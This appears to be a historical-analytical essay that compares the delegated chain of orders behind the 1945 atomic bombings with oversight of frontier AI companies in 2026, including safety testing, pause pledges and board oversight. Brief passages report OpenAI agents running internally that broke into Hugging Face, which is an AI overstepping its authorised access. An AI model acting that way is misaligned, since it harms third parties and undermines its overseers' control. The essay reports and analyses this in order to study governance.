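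One of Groves's own stories also counts against the simple sunk-cost explanation. The Marshall Foundation (2023) quotes his account of asking Marshall when the war would end "if the Atomic Bomb is not used". Groves was considering a 100-million-dollar expansion of the Oak Ridge plant, but did not want to go ahead if the war would end before July 1946. Marshall said it would, so the expansion was pointless. Someone driven by sunk costs would be unlikely to reason this way. Groves had also asked the Army's chief of staff how the war would go without the bomb, which was the comparison needed for a real decision about using it, but he used the answer to decide whether to expand a plant.

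Truman is the worst fit. He resembles Staw's students who inherited someone else's choice and so had the least to justify. Groves was relieved to find on 25 April that the new president "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent", in words Wellerstein quotes. When a reader of Wellerstein's blog suggested the cost as a motive for the bombing, Wellerstein replied that accountability was a big force for Groves personally, though probably not his main motive, and that it did not explain Stimson or Truman. That seems right. Money helps to explain why the planners never drew up a plan for leaving the bomb unused. No document shows that it moved Truman, but because he relied on their plans, it could affect the outcome without moving him.

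### Trinity and Potsdam

Truman put off the Potsdam conference until he could know whether the bomb worked, although he told some people that he was waiting for the budget. Once he had fixed the conference for mid-July, its date became Los Alamos's deadline for the Trinity test. According to Bernstein, in March the project planned the test for 4 July, on 9 June it moved the date to 13 July, and on 30 June it settled on 16 July, the day before the conference opened.

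Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues had been "under incredible pressure to get it done before the Potsdam meeting". The project's meteorologist had preferred 18 to 21 July. On the night of the 15th thunderstorms crossed the test site, and rain after the explosion could have brought radioactive dust down on people living nearby. Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test for an hour and a half and then went ahead.

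All this hurry probably did not bring Hiroshima forward by a day. The Hiroshima bomb was the gun type, which needed no test, and its date depended on how quickly Oak Ridge could produce uranium-235. But the schedule did determine when the Allies offered Japan terms. On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram with the expected dates of the bombing. Truman said that it was just what he wanted and, according to Stimson's diary, that it "gave him his cue for his warning", meaning the Potsdam Declaration. The Allies issued it two days later, and the bomb fell eleven days after that. Truman could instead have given Japan a fixed period to reply and held the bomb until it answered.

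The defence of this haste is that the war was killing people every day. Stimson told Groves in 1942 that a single day was worth saving, which was a sensible order for building a weapon but a less sensible rule for deciding how to use it. The order to bomb came only nine days after the test, and apparently nobody used that time to reconsider whether to give a warning.

### The German bomb

Fear of Germany started the project, but for years nobody knew how close the Germans were to a bomb. In *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*, from March 1942, Bush wrote that "we may be engaged in a race toward realization", but that, if so, he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. At the end of that year the project's leaders still did not know whether they were ahead, although the German army had already given up on building a bomb in time for the war.

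In November 1944, an Allied scientific intelligence mission called Alsos, which followed the armies across Europe, seized papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a weapon. The Manhattan Project had begun out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and that reason was gone half a year before Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. He described his colleagues' reasons for staying in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could come afterwards. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about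 the work and were content to let others decide. Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's experimental physics division, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he would have liked to think he had stopped to take stock when Germany fell. He said that leaving had not occurred to him, and he compared himself and his colleagues to automatons.

In the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that his laboratory had never "worked harder at the speedup than in the period after the German surrender". He also said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. Groves testified at the same hearing that there had been no acceleration on his side, because his orders had always been to produce the bomb at the earliest possible date. Both accounts can be true, because any large project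 works hardest just before it finishes. The rush in the summer of 1945 therefore doesn't prove that the scientists had found a new motive, though it does show that losing their old one when Germany surrendered did not slow them down.

The reasons that officials gave changed as follows.

| Date | Who | Reason for the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Bush to Roosevelt | A weapon a thousand times more powerful than existing explosives might decide a war |
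| March 1942 | Bush to Roosevelt | The country may be in a race with Germany |
| October 1942 | Stimson to Groves | To end the war as early as possible |
| April 1945 | Groves to Stimson | To defeat Japan sooner, and to keep the United States safer by staying ahead |

Groves put the second part of his 1945 reason on the first page of his memorandum, where he wrote that if the country continued to lead in atomic weapons "its future will be much safer". But the list shows that officials had held a broader view all along. Bush's 1941 letter and Stimson's order would both have justified the bomb against any enemy. The men in Washington therefore lost only one of several reasons in 1944, when the scientists who had joined to beat Hitler lost theirs. This is probably why the discovery in Strasbourg did not cause an argument in the War Department, where nobody had ever said that the project should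 end if Germany dropped out.

### Belfield's question

In his 2022 essay *Are You Really in a Race?*, Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, compared Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked on American nuclear war plans in the late 1950s because he believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had four. Both men were clever and well informed, yet they thought they were losing a race when the other side was barely competing. By the time they found out, the weapons existed and other people controlled them. Belfield wanted people who work on AI to check such beliefs before acting on them.

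Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission, and Germany had some of the best physicists in the world. If the Germans had been close, waiting for proof could have been fatal. I think this justifies starting the project but not failing to check on the Germans' progress, and Bush's 1942 admission supports Belfield on that point. It is more awkward for Belfield that checking changed so little. The Alsos mission established that there was no race, and only one physicist left the project.

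The comparison also applies only partly to AI. A frontier company sees its rivals' models every few weeks and can buy access to them, so the competition is real. But the company has to guess, much as Bush did, what the others are training, what they hold back for their own use, and how much safety work they skip.

### Testing time and the stock market

Deadline pressure in AI showed most clearly in the shrinking time for safety tests. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024 the company squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and staff told the *Washington Post* that it had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers were getting only days. OpenAI answered, correctly, that automated tests had made the work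 more efficient, but automated tests also missed GPT-4o's flattery later that month.

Several things have changed since then. Laws in California and the European Union require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Outsiders can examine more than a finished model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the company was bringing in staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Monitoring has also become a significant expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The government has also delayed releases. According to Fortune (2026), export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks, and officials'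 findings forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Financial pressure has grown at the same time. In August, when OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model and Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told the site that how long the caution lasted would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside. So far, preparing to go public has not kept OpenAI from slowing down.

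Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. Its structure gives outside shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's report on the filing, so they can't vote to make the company hurry. They can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who hold stock and make it more expensive for the company to raise money for computers. Investors will know more than Congressman Engel did, because a listed company has to publish its accounts. Those accounts show what a company spends on a model, but little about whether the company should release that model.

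### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a promise to pause that was supposed to withstand this kind of pressure. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. The new text separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the strictest safeguards into the second group. In place of the promise, the company committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. According to *Time*, Anthropic would consider a delay if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

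Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It had other reasons too. The thresholds had proved hard to apply, because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped in 2023. Some of the strongest security measures were probably beyond any single company.

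The harshest critic was Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which has long thought Anthropic too interested in distant catastrophes and not enough in present harms. She said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The timing supports that reading less than it seems to, because Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. That institute's reviewers complained more narrowly that companies were moving the goalposts, and they want Anthropic to restore the commitment.

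I think the reviewers have the stronger argument. Competition wasn't new in 2026. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and its promise to pause was worth making only because pausing would at some point hurt its business. The policy had also been loosening for some time. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level, including warning signs to test for, before it had a model at the third. It dropped that wording in an October 2024 revision, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections with only general thresholds for the fourth. Each change had a reason and went through the company's own process.

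Anthropic could well be right about its rivals, who probably would have carried on if it had paused alone. But its argument also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. Right or wrong, revising the pledge was a decision rather than drift. The people in charge considered the pledge, could have kept it, and published their reasons for giving it up, whereas nobody in the War Department did as much when Germany turned out to have no bomb.

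### OpenAI's competitor clause

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

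The Decoder noted that the clause came shortly after the reports of shortened testing. Fortune (2025) listed the clause among the main criticisms of OpenAI's new framework and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who saw a race to the bottom. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its own policy the year before.

The conditions are better than the critics allowed, because a company that must announce the change cannot quietly match a careless rival. But OpenAI itself judges whether all four are met, through the same leaders who rule on safety recommendations under its *Preparedness Framework*. The clause also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to a reckless rival but has no provision for raising them when a rival turns out to be more careful.

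The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. On 18 August it said that it was rewriting the document, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old framework to classify a model and pointed readers to the announcement containing the clause. Whether the rewritten framework keeps the clause will be a good test of how seriously OpenAI means its recent talk of restraint. As far as is publicly known, the company has never invoked it.

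### The Pacing the Frontier letter

If each company's caution depends on the others', the natural remedy is for them to be cautious together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its headline from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Each player would also gain by breaking a promise not to race, so only a penalty for racing changes the result.

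That may be the wrong game if the people running the companies believe that a race could end in disaster for everybody, including the winner. Each of them would then rather slow down, provided that the others do. They would need assurance that the others were slowing down too, and reliable ways of checking on one another could be enough. This matters for policy because inspection is easier to arrange than punishment.

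*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of the frontier AI companies published in late July 2026, warns that AI which automates AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It says that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to pace progress deliberately. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, and does not ask anyone to slow down now.

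The letter opened with 1,171 names and soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Szilard's petition never reached the president, whereas the head of a company signed this letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn's staff figures, in which 9.8 per cent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The staff figures include sales staff and lawyers, so the share among researchers must be higher.

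The letter won so many signatures partly because it asks for so little, which Mowshowitz counts as skill. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it still understated the danger. He objected to phrases such as "emerging risks", which a worried signer can read as human extinction and a calm official as a software problem. Szilard had faced the same trade-off when he rewrote his petition, and he ended with conditions that the government could say it had met. A request for tools runs a similar risk, because a government can fund research into verification for years while the companies go on as before.

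The executives attached heavier conditions to their own offers. According to the Future of Life Institute, every company that had endorsed a possible pause by the summer wanted several rich companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time, on terms outsiders could verify. None offered to go first, and none had said what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would judge. In September the legislators behind three state AI laws published a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the companies to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

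The companies have at least begun to discuss particulars. Altman has taken his employees through three proposals that the industry had been considering, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which stressed how hard it would be to get all the developers to agree. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI favours joint action by the companies combined with government measures that change their incentives, and promises concrete proposals later. Amodei went further in a second essay on pacing in early December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic is already running a 14-day version of that limit internally, according to Parekh (2026),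 in *AI*. It is a small step, but Anthropic took it without waiting for its rivals, something the company had said in February it made no sense to promise.

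## Delegated orders and what leaders knew

Money, deadlines and rivals kept the project moving, but somebody still had to order an attack. Authority ran from Truman through Stimson and Marshall to a general in the Pacific, then to officers and flight crews on the island of Tinian. Truman put almost nothing about the attack in writing. He also may not have understood that Hiroshima was a city or that a second bomb would follow within days.

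### Forty-five minutes in April

Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April, thirteen days after he became president, in a meeting that lasted 45 minutes at most. Groves's 23-page report covered the project's history, how the weapons worked, the plants, security, the partnership with Britain, raw materials, foreign research, the cost and postwar plans. When Truman complained about having to read papers, Stimson told him they could not put it more concisely. The plan for using the bomb was one of the report's topics, and according to Burr it "had already crystallized".

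Stimson's own three pages, which Wellerstein reproduces, were about the future. He called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", warned that it might one day destroy modern civilisation, and predicted that the United States would not keep its monopoly. Truman therefore learned a good deal about the engineering and the possible consequences, but nobody asked him to approve an attack on a city.

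It was reasonable for Truman to rely on Stimson after that. A new president could not run a weapons project while also running a world war, and Stimson had overseen this one for years. But delegation works only if the people given the work bring back the questions that need the president's judgement. Stimson consulted Truman several times about what to tell Stalin, but the only possible target he pressed him about was Kyoto.

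### How Stimson saved Kyoto

The Target Committee had put Kyoto at the top of its list. Groves later recalled that when he showed Stimson the choices on 30 May, Stimson said he did not want Kyoto bombed and that on this matter he was "the kingpin". On 1 June Stimson told General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, that Kyoto was the one city his aircraft must not bomb without permission. Stimson had visited Kyoto in the 1920s and valued it as Japan's old capital and a centre of its culture. Historians disagree about how far he was also trying to ease his conscience or thinking of postwar relations with Japan.

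On 2 July, a month after Stimson's refusal, the planners were still compiling a data sheet on Kyoto's factories, including a new one that could make 400 aircraft engines a month. On 21 July Harrison cabled Stimson at Potsdam that the military advisers in Washington still favoured bombing Kyoto, which he called Stimson's "pet city". Stimson refused again and took the matter to Truman, who backed him. Groves said in his interview of about 1963 that Kyoto ought to put up a statue to Stimson, but according to Wellerstein he still regarded Stimson's actions as "interference".

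A cabinet member had to refuse several times over two months and win the president's support to remove one city from the list. The planners then added Nagasaki, so the number of possible targets stayed at four.

### Stimson's diary and Truman's journal

Stimson raised Kyoto with Truman for the last time on 24 July. According to his diary, he argued that the "wanton act" of bombing the city would leave the Japanese so bitter that they might side with the Russians rather than the Americans after the war. He wrote that Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis".

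Truman's journal entry of 25 July describes a different agreement. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at military objectives and "soldiers and sailors", and to spare women and children. He also wrote that they could not drop it on Kyoto or Tokyo, the old and new capitals. He added that he and Stimson agreed, and that the target would be "a purely military one".

No city on the list fitted that description. Most people in all four cities were civilians, and the planners had looked for large urban areas. In his account of the conversation, Stimson mentions no order to spare women and children.

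The older explanation, which Burr attributes to Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank among others, is that Truman either did not understand the bomb's power or deceived himself about the targets. The case for self-deception is fairly strong. Four days before the journal entry, Truman had received Groves's report of an explosion equal to at least 15,000 tons of TNT, and in the entry itself he called the bomb the most terrible thing ever discovered. If Bernstein is right about Byrnes, Truman had also known since June that the Interim Committee wanted to hit a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

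Wellerstein takes the entry literally, as Truman's honest record of what he thought he and Stimson had agreed. As Ross explains the argument, Stimson caused the confusion because he was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated its contrast with Hiroshima. Hiroshima did have an army depot and a port, so Stimson could have misled Truman without saying anything false.

### The drafts of Truman's radio address

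The White House statement issued after Hiroshima is little help in choosing between these readings. Arthur Page, a vice president of the telephone company AT&T and an old friend of Stimson, wrote most of it, and Truman changed nothing. The radio address that Truman gave on the evening of 9 August is better evidence, because he wrote the first draft himself on the ship home from Europe. Wellerstein (2018), in *A “purely military” target?*, compares the final text with five typed drafts from the papers of Samuel Rosenman, one of Truman's speechwriters:

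- The first draft barely mentions the bomb. Under one passage somebody has written by hand, "Why we dropped bomb on Hiroshima."
- In the second, Hiroshima is "purely a military base", chosen to spare "women and children and innocent civilians" in the first attack.
- The third keeps that claim and adds a line about the Soviet declaration of war.
- The fourth moves the passage on the bomb towards the end.
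- The fifth adds a defence of the bomb, partly taken from a letter that Archibald MacLeish of the State Department sent on 8 August. Hiroshima is still "purely" a base.
- In the address as Truman gave it, Hiroshima is "a military base", and the aim was to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible".

The second draft closely resembles Truman's journal entry of 25 July. Either Truman supplied the words, or his staff took them from the journal. On the morning of 8 August Stimson showed him an aerial photograph of Hiroshima in ruins, and Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" he bore. American newspapers were reporting that the bomb had destroyed 60 per cent of the city. Wellerstein thinks the word "purely" disappeared because Truman now knew it was wrong.

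The dates do not quite fit this account. The fifth draft contains material from a letter of 8 August, so the word was probably still there after Truman had seen the photograph. His staff may have been slow to update the draft, or the phrase may never have depended on what he knew. The final version still calls Hiroshima a military base, which Truman could no longer have believed. Fewer than a tenth of the casualties were military. Whatever he had thought in July, he was misleading the public by the evening of 9 August.

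Even so, the drafts make an honest misunderstanding in July more plausible, because someone inventing a cover story is unlikely to have begun with a claim that one photograph could disprove. Wellerstein calls his argument highly interpretive, and nobody is likely to find proof of what Truman pictured when he heard "Hiroshima". The answer matters mainly for deciding who was at fault. If Truman deceived himself, he had the facts and avoided them, but if he misunderstood, the men who knew what Hiroshima was had never made it plain to him.

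### The order of 25 July

According to Burr, the top commanders of the Army Air Forces asked Marshall for a written order to bomb, apparently because they did not want to be responsible for the first atomic attack on a city. On 22 July Marshall, who was at Potsdam, told Handy, the acting chief of staff in Washington, to prepare a draft. Groves wrote the text, which went to Potsdam on 24 July. The next day Marshall replied that Stimson had approved it, and Handy signed.

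The order, published as Handy (1945), *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, is addressed to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army's strategic bombers in the Pacific. It has four short paragraphs:

1. The 509th Composite Group, the specially trained bomber unit, will drop its first "special bomb" as soon as the weather permits visual bombing after about 3 August. The target will be Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki.
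2. The group will drop additional bombs on the same targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Further instructions will follow about any other targets.
3. Only the Secretary of War and the president may release information about the weapon.
4. The order comes "by direction and with the approval of" the Secretary of War and the Chief of Staff.

The president appears only in the order's paragraph about publicity. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* nevertheless comments that Truman "of course" provided the ultimate authorization. That is right in the sense that Truman was commander-in-chief, he knew the attack was coming, and his generals would not have gone ahead against his wishes. He wrote in his journal that the bomb would be used by 10 August, and that he was sure Japan would reject the warning that came first.

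But "of course" goes beyond the evidence. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that Stimson and Marshall, who approved the order, would not necessarily have thought that Truman wanted or needed to see it. All three men were at Potsdam, so someone could easily have mentioned it to him, but no document from the time records that anyone did.

On 30 July Stimson sent Truman a memorandum, and Truman wrote on the back: "Suggestions approved. Release when ready but not sooner than August 2." Some historians have looked for Truman's approval of the bomb in this note, and David McCullough, in his 1992 biography, took it as the final go-ahead. Not Even Past, a history website, points out that Stimson was asking about the statement to the press, so "release" referred to that statement. The note was the closest Truman came in writing to a positive decision about using the bomb.

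Groves had an interest in describing Truman's part as "noninterference", since the word implies that Groves ran the operation while the president looked on. But his biographer Norris similarly calls it a decision "not to override previous plans". Burr contrasts this with the view of Alperovitz and Sherwin that Truman made "a real decision" by choosing between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare. According to an intermediate account in Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, Truman had accepted his advisers' plan to drop the bomb once the military had it ready, and he later claimed more responsibility than the documents support.

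Groves's word, "noninterference", fits the documents well. But once the order was issued on 25 July, the bombing would go ahead unless somebody stopped it, so not interfering meant allowing it. Nothing in the order required anyone to go back to the president.

### Why Nagasaki needed no new order

Bad weather delayed the first attack until 6 August. The second bomb was an "additional" one under the order's second paragraph, so the officers on Tinian could drop it once it was ready and the sky was clear. They had planned the attack for 11 August, but the forecast was poor, so they moved it forward two days, which did not require Washington's permission.

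Stimson and Truman had discussed at Potsdam which city to destroy and which to spare, but the crew then made the final choice because of cloud and fuel. They flew first to Kokura, where smoke and cloud hid the aiming point, and went on to Nagasaki, which was also on the list. Nagasaki was cloudy too, and the aircraft was short of fuel. Frederick Ashworth, the Navy commander in charge of the bomb, agreed to approach by radar, although the order called for visual bombing. The bombardier reported finding a gap in the clouds at the last moment. The bomb exploded over an industrial valley well away from the planned aiming point.

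Truman may not have expected any of this so soon. Harrison sent the telegram that gave him his cue for the Potsdam Declaration. Wellerstein explains that the telegram that arrived early on 24 July covered only bombs of the "tested type", the implosion design exploded at Trinity.

| Bomb | Date in the telegram | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-type bomb | Not listed | Destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August |
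| First implosion bomb after Trinity | Ready about 6 August | Destroyed Nagasaki on 9 August |
| Next implosion bomb | Ready about 24 August | Ahead of schedule and about a week from use on 10 August |

Harrison expected perhaps three more in September and seven or more in December. Anyone who missed the words "tested type" would have expected one bomb in early August and no other until the 24th. Groves's April forecast, which put several weeks between the first two bombs, would have left a similar impression.

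Truman's journal complicates this explanation a little. The date he gave, 10 August, is not in that telegram but matches a separate cable, in which Harrison said the first operation was almost certain before 10 August. Anyone who compared the two cables could have worked out that two bombs would be ready in the first ten days of the month, but there is no sign that anybody did this for Truman. Marshall was better informed, because on 30 July Groves sent him a schedule showing that the gun-type bomb's components had reached Tinian and the parts of the next weapon were leaving San Francisco.

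On 9 August, after Nagasaki had been bombed, Truman wrote to Senator Richard Russell that he regretted "the necessity of wiping out whole populations" and would not do it until it was absolutely necessary. In his radio address that evening he described attacks on industrial cities as still to come. Wellerstein concludes that Truman had no advance warning of the second bomb. According to the Next Big Idea Club summary, the Nagasaki attack was already under way when he learned what Hiroshima really was.

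Burr reports that Bernstein and Sherwin argue that Washington could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki by keeping control of the bombs instead of delegating it to Groves, because Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to make Japan surrender. Maddox answers that Japanese hardliners could have explained away a single bomb. Japanese documents contain evidence for both views. After Hiroshima, Foreign Minister Togo told the cabinet that it was time to accept the Potsdam terms, and the emperor wanted an early end to the war, but the Army wanted to wait until it knew what had happened in the city.

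If Truman had kept the decision on the second bomb for himself, he might well have approved it, but he would at least have had the photograph of Hiroshima and the news of the Soviet attack in front of him. Under the order Groves wrote, the date of the second attack depended on the assembly crew and the weather. Events in Tokyo, Moscow or Washington between 6 and 9 August could not change that date unless someone stepped in. Truman stepped in on 10 August, the day after the second attack.

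### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A nonprofit board then controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but nobody told the directors about the launch in advance. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified about this in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner presented the launch as part of a wider pattern of secrecy. Lopatto (2026) reports in *The Verge* that Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things".

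OpenAI's executives may innocently have thought there was little to report, since the company called ChatGPT a research preview and built it on a model that had finished training months earlier. Stimson and Marshall may also have thought that the president did not need to see an order carrying out a plan he already knew about. In both cases subordinates judged what their superiors needed to know. Truman seems to have been content with that, but Toner was not, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She had voted to dismiss him, so she had a reason to present his conduct in a bad light.

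Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI released the model publicly in March 2023. The Deployment Safety Board, the two companies' joint review body, had not yet evaluated it. According to CryptoRank, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted in her trial testimony that the model posed no major risk, but she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". The test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

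This failure differed from the one at Nagasaki because the officers on Tinian had an order that allowed them to bomb again. The test in India went ahead without a required review, and the company running it did not answer to OpenAI's directors. A board in that position depends on someone telling it that a rule has been broken.

A false report is worse than none, because a reassured person stops asking. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The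 Mendocino Voice (2026).

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman skipped the review. When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

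An advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case concerned Musk's own claims against the company, so the verdict does not settle whether the former directors were right about what Altman told them.

The directors had also found that they had less power than it seemed. They dismissed Altman, but within days he was back as chief executive and McCauley had resigned. She testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to describe "an evil coup". Truman knew less than he should have about the bombing, but the generals obeyed his order to stop.

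### Who must be told now and who can refuse

OpenAI has since changed its structure. Delaware's attorney general accepted its October 2025 reorganisation on terms that let a safety committee of the nonprofit's board halt a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report serious incidents to that office within 15 days.

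| Who | What they are told | Can they refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | The Safety Advisory Group's findings and advice | Yes, he or someone he designates makes the final decision |
| OpenAI's directors | What managers report, and staff warnings under SB 53 at least quarterly | Yes, the board can reverse the decision and its safety committee can halt a release |
| California | Summaries of internal risk, and serious incidents | No, but the attorney general can seek fines |
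| US government | What companies share under a voluntary testing framework | In practice it has delayed or suspended models |

The federal government's power to refuse is the newest and the least clearly defined. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. That would be much closer control than Truman had over the bomb, since in 1945 the government approved a list of cities and left the rest to the Air Force, whereas here it wanted to approve each customer. But the request concerned customers' access, not OpenAI's own use of the model.

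Staff concerns can also reach the people who decide. In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The directors' position is harder to judge, because a safety committee can halt a release only if it hears about the release in time, and it gets most of its information from the managers it is supposed to check.

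The closest equivalent to the 1945 order is a company's internal use of its own models. In November OpenAI described separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said that it tests a model's alignment and monitors its behaviour when staff use it. But once a company has approved a model for internal use, staff can run more copies of it on new tasks without asking for a new decision each time. The order's second paragraph worked the same way for additional bombs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were already running inside the company, so a director's power to refuse a release would not have applied to them. To control internal use, directors would have to approve what a model may do and for how long, and be told when its work changes.

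## When the process was stopped

The day after the Nagasaki attack, Truman ended the arrangement that let officers in the Pacific drop each atomic bomb as it became ready. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted work on their most capable models. These cases suggest that people can stop such a project after it has begun, and they help to explain when.

### The halt of 10 August 1945

On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that the next bomb was ahead of schedule. The project had used its first plutonium core in the Trinity test and its second at Nagasaki. It could ship the third to Tinian within days, and crews could drop it on Japan within a week. Marshall wrote by hand at the bottom of the memorandum that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President".

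That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people "too horrible" and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

The order of events is uncertain because nobody knows exactly when Marshall read the memorandum and replied. The account of Truman's reasons comes from one man's diary, which Wellerstein trusts, but Marshall's note is independent evidence that the rule had changed. Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but papers from the time show him doing all he could to get the next bomb ready. Wellerstein counts him among the generals pressing for another attack.

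Marshall's sentence reversed the effect of the order of 25 July. From then on, the bombing would continue only if the president authorized it.

Truman's halt to the atomic bombing was a decision in the strict sense. He had the power to stop, since even generals who wanted to continue obeyed him. He could also have continued, because another bomb was on the way and the bombing order was in force. He knew roughly what a bomb did to a city, and he had about a week before the next one could be dropped.

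In his Potsdam journal in July, Truman had written of soldiers and sailors as the target. Now, two days after Stimson showed him the photograph of Hiroshima, he was talking about children. The question also reached him quickly, because Groves had to tell only Marshall, who was in Washington with the president. But Marshall and Stimson had been just as close to Truman at Potsdam. A more important change was that in July they had approved one order covering every bomb to come, whereas Groves's memorandum raised the question of a particular bomb that had not yet left the United States.

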